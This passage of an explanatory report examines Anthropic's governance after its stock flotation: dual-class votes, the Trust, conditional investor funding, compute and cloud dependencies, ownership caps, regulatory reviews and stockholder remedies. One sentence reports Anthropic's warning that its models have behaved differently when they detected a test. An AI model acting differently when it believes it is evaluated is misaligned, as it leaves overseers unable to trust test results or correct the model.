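Anthropic warns in its registration statement that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". If the company performs badly, they can sell their shares or complain, but they cannot vote the founders out. Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years because shareholders who cannot replace directors have little influence over the managers those directors supervise.

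Companies with more than one class of stock have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of all US flotations in 2025 had more than one class, including 15 of the 31 technology flotations. Over the previous four and a half decades, about 10% of all flotations did. Ritter also found that, among technology companies that have gone public since 1980, those with dual-class stock outperformed similar companies by about 19 percentage points in the three years after flotation, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

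The returns are evidence against the claim that buyers of such shares usually lose money, but much weaker evidence that unequal votes make companies perform better. Founders can demand control more easily when investors are competing to buy in, so the companies with the best prospects may be the most likely to have two share classes. Three years is also a short time to judge a structure that could last decades, and harm from entrenched managers may appear only later. Few, if any, of the companies in Ritter's data had a financially disinterested trust electing most of the board.

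Anthropic's defenders also argue, without relying on returns, that insulated directors can put the public interest first even when the share price falls. Gadinis (2026) finds legal support for this in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a Delaware ruling from July 2026. The court held that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of others. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to weigh more than profit. Trustees who hold no stock appointed most of those directors.

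Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that governance can protect Anthropic's promises but is not enough to ensure they are kept, because someone also has to discover and report failures. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Giving shareholders more votes would not uncover such problems, but taking their votes away leaves one fewer group that could punish directors for hiding them.

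The structure is supposed to insulate decisions about releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model from shareholder pressure, but Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a safety committee with express authority to halt a release, under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general.

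## What influence do investors have without votes?

Amazon and Google have no general votes, and no other outside investor has enough votes to win. But both also have contracts to sell Anthropic computing power, finance the company and resell its models. Lichtenberg compares their position with Microsoft's in 1997, when it bought $150 million of non-voting stock in Apple, which was close to bankruptcy. At the same time, Apple agreed to make Microsoft's web browser the default on its computers.

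In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it may not be able to foresee or limit the resulting conflicts. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights that their shares don't give them, but that the existence of those rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Most of the public evidence concerns what investors could do rather than what they have done.

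### Money that depends on conditions

Google, Amazon and AMD have each promised money that Anthropic can collect only if something else happens first.

| Investor | What releases the money | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic meets revenue targets | $10 billion after the flotation |
| Amazon | Amazon delivers computing capacity | $15 billion as of June 2026 |
| AMD | AMD's chips are delivered and running | Up to $2.5 billion after the flotation |

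Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, who read the contracts Anthropic filed with its registration statement. Just before the flotation, $20 billion of conditional money remained, and Google's $10 billion share purchase used half of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that Amazon's facility started at $20 billion and that Amazon's purchase of Series H stock used $5 billion of it. Anthropic can draw on the facility as Amazon meets its delivery milestones, until 30 months after the flotation, or about May 2029 (Cape Fear Advisors).

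Amazon's milestones depend on Amazon's own performance, so if Amazon delivered late, Anthropic would be short of both chips and money. Google's condition bears more directly on safety, because Anthropic could miss a revenue target and lose funding if it held back a model it considered dangerous.

But the remaining conditional money, about $27.5 billion in all, is now small compared with Anthropic's funds. The company had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and the flotation added roughly $117 billion. Google's condition would have mattered much more in March 2026, when Anthropic signed the agreement.

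Outsiders can't tell how strict the conditions are. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets that Google's investment depends on, the units of capacity that Amazon's depends on, the price of each group of chips and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. US securities rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and not material. Google would have almost no leverage if Anthropic could meet a revenue target even after delaying a model for six months, but it would have a lot if the target were just above Anthropic's forecast.

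### Chips, cloud capacity and rent

Anthropic owes its suppliers far more than they have promised to invest in it. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors found in the final prospectus that Anthropic also owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033.

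Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a test for boards that promise to put safety first: calculate what a 90-day delay would cost, including the computing bills that would continue. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion in commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. It has enough cash to pay that $17 billion many times over, and it could keep selling its existing models during a delay.

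Anthropic would find a long slowdown much harder. EconoTimes reports that the company's commitments total roughly $900 billion, and that Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital has said it must grow substantially to meet them. These commitments put pressure on Anthropic to grow even if no supplier asks it for anything.

Investors have no formal role in release decisions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Sharma notes that if they want to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

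Broadcom has the most unusual arrangement. It leases computing equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for about $125.2 billion over five years and has agreed to lend up to $42 billion toward the rent. Anthropic borrows by giving Broadcom notes in place of some of the rent, so it receives no cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Interest compounds quarterly, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one.

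Broadcom is Anthropic's landlord, its potential lender and, since November, a shareholder. Its stake is under 0.1% of the company, so any serious influence would come from the lease and the notes, especially if Anthropic fell behind on the rent. As long as Anthropic pays on time, the loan offer gives Anthropic more financial flexibility.

A supplier could also apply pressure by serving other customers first. Anthropic warns that cloud companies may favor their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon would hurt its own investment by doing this deliberately. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion in September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it.

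But Amazon could easily do without Anthropic's orders. Anthropic's annual commitment to Amazon equals about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, and its commitment to Google about 4% of Alphabet's. For Broadcom, the figure is at least 39%. If Anthropic threatened to place its next orders elsewhere, Broadcom would have much more reason to make concessions than Amazon or Google.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

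Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, then fell to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The dollar amount still rose, to roughly $15 billion in those nine months, because Anthropic's total revenue grew so quickly.

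Three of Anthropic's competitors run the marketplaces through which it reaches many of its customers. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses, and Amazon sells its Nova models. Anthropic acknowledges that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms and may use this information to compete with it. They could also raise their fees, which increased by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. Rising sales alone could explain that increase, so it isn't evidence of pressure.

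Losing a cloud marketplace would probably hurt Anthropic more than losing a conditional investment. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but large companies can be slow to approve a new supplier, and some would switch to a model already available through their cloud account. But a cloud company that dropped Claude would lose its fees and might lose customers to a rival cloud that still offered it.

### Do competing backers limit one another?

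Anthropic responds to worries about dependence by saying it has several suppliers. It runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, and says it can move work among them based on price and performance. It sells Claude on all three large cloud platforms and also contracts directly with customers, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) describes.

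Having several suppliers gives Anthropic good protection against one company dictating terms. If Google demanded that Anthropic delay a product that competed with Gemini, Anthropic could turn to Amazon, which would welcome the business. But most of Anthropic's computing capacity comes from a handful of companies under long contracts. Anthropic can move a task from Google's chips to Amazon's only if Amazon has chips to spare, and it would still have to pay Google.

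Competition among Anthropic's backers also does not offset the interests they share. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all gain when Anthropic buys more computing power and sells more of its products. They might disagree about which chips it should use, but none has an obvious financial reason to want it to slow down.

### What do the ownership caps measure?

Amazon's 14.6% stake fits under its 12% cap if the cap is based on a total that includes shares Anthropic hasn't issued yet. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, which is nearly 3 billion more than the number outstanding. The broadest count in the prospectus is 18.1 billion shares, or about 16.6 billion without those reserved for Amazon's unconverted notes. Since 16.6 billion is close to 16.1 billion, the total used for the cap probably includes most of the shares promised to employees and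 others, but not those reserved for Amazon's notes.

Anthropic can't rely on this cap to keep Amazon's stake small, because Amazon could choose to waive it at the flotation. Investors sometimes want such limits so that they stay below regulatory or accounting thresholds. Amazon could also sell some of its shares, drop below 12% and convert more notes, so the cap limits only how much it can own at one time.

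Google's ownership cap is 14.99%. Under its agreement to buy shares at the flotation, if the purchase took Google over its ownership threshold, Anthropic would issue fewer shares and Google would put the rest of the money into a rollover note, a form of debt. Google didn't need a note because it received the full $10 billion of stock and still owned only 13.4% of the outstanding shares. Its percentage would be even lower if unissued shares were counted. If the cap is based on outstanding shares, Google could buy roughly 200 million more, worth about $17 billion at the flotation price.

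Raising either cap would give the investor a larger claim on profits but no ordinary votes. The lack of votes also affects disclosure. Cape Fear Advisors found that the prospectus sections on principal shareholders and related parties are based on voting securities, so Anthropic's largest owners fall outside the sections where a reader would normally look for conflicts of interest.

### What did regulators find?

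Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy. This is the lowest of three levels of control in UK merger law, and a company can reach it through commercial agreements as well as shares. In 2024, the CMA could review such a deal only if the target had more than £70 million of UK turnover, or if the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in Britain and the deal increased their share.

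The CMA cleared both investments in 2024, but only its Google decision is evidence about influence. In September, it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic met neither size test, so it didn't have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November, it concluded that Google had not acquired material influence, but the relationship was much smaller then, before the $121.3 billion commitment and the funding tied to revenue targets. The Amazon decision is even less relevant now, because Anthropic had around $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and almost certainly passes the turnover test, even though Parliament has since raised the threshold to £100 million.

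In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It examined the contracts rather than whether a merger had occurred. The FTC staff report, published a year later, found that the partnerships gave cloud companies some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, as well as access to sensitive technical and business information. They also required AI developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers.

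The report supports the critics' account of how a cloud company can gain influence without votes. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because the staff described many confidential terms without naming the partnership they came from. It also didn't find that any company had broken the law. Khan, who has since left the FTC, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

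In November 2024, after a court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, the US Justice Department asked for an order that would have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected, telling the court that a forced sale would help OpenAI and Microsoft. The department dropped the request in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The case concerned competition in search, so dropping the request did not resolve how much influence Google has over Anthropic.

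### Could investors repeat what happened at OpenAI?

The best-known example of investors prevailing without votes is at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat and no power to remove a director. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board agreed to reinstate him within days.

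Several of the same conditions exist at Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run AI laboratories that could hire its staff and provide the computers they would need. Anthropic's employees own valuable stock, and since the company went public they can watch its price fall during a crisis. An employee who left for a competitor would lose Class E stock, but that stock pays nothing, so few would stay to keep it.

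Anthropic's board would start from a stronger position than OpenAI's in other respects. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for cloud computing and needed more money, while Anthropic has several suppliers and a very large cash reserve. OpenAI's directors also chose their own successors, so the dispute ended once enough of them agreed to leave. At Anthropic, the Trust could replace a director who resigned under pressure with someone who held the same view, so investors would have to persuade the trustees too.

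The trustees' lack of a financial stake offers less protection against investor pressure than it may seem to. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman held no equity in the company either. They agreed to reinstate him because they faced the prospect of having almost no company left to govern, and Anthropic's trustees could face the same choice.

Anthropic's founders are also in a much stronger position than Altman was. If Dario Amodei were dismissed, he would still belong to Founder LLC, which decides the election of three directors. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, founders and employees could together overrule the Trust. Investors would have the most influence when helping a founder who already had the staff's support. They would have much less chance of forcing out a chief executive whom the founders, the staff and the Trust all wanted to keep.

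The comparison with OpenAI is also little help in predicting how a dispute over safety would go. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found OpenAI's board acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. The directors never gave the staff a detailed public reason for the dismissal. A board that could point to a specific danger in a model might keep more of its employees on its side.

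### What can stockholders still do in court?

The filed Trust Agreement allows outside stockholders to enforce its terms, but few could qualify. A stockholder or group must hold at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a year before suing, and keep it until the case ends. The calculation leaves out the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. The 10% requirement appears to rule out Amazon and Google, since it is based on voting power and Class N shares have none.

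If Anthropic has around 9 billion Class A shares, 10% would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation price. Menlo, Lightspeed and Iconiq together owned roughly that much, so they could barely qualify to enforce the agreement, and only if all their stock carries votes and none of them sells. The company, the voting trustees and Founder LLC have separate rights to enforce it. Sharma points out that these restrictions apply only to enforcing the Trust and stockholders keep their other legal remedies.

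Delaware law sets a low ownership threshold for lawsuits over Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation. Stockholders of a listed company can sue if they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google far exceed it. Stockholders could argue either that the directors had given too little weight to their financial interests or that the directors had neglected the public.

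Either would struggle to win. Directors legally meet their duty to balance these interests if their decision was informed, they had no personal stake in it, and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. A board that delayed a model after a serious safety review should pass that test easily.

Stockholders without votes can also ask to inspect company records for a proper purpose, sue on the company's behalf if directors act disloyally, and still vote as a class on certain charter changes that would harm their shares. Federal law also lets investors who buy shares in the public offering sue if the prospectus misled them about something important, including Anthropic's dealings with the suppliers that own large stakes in it.
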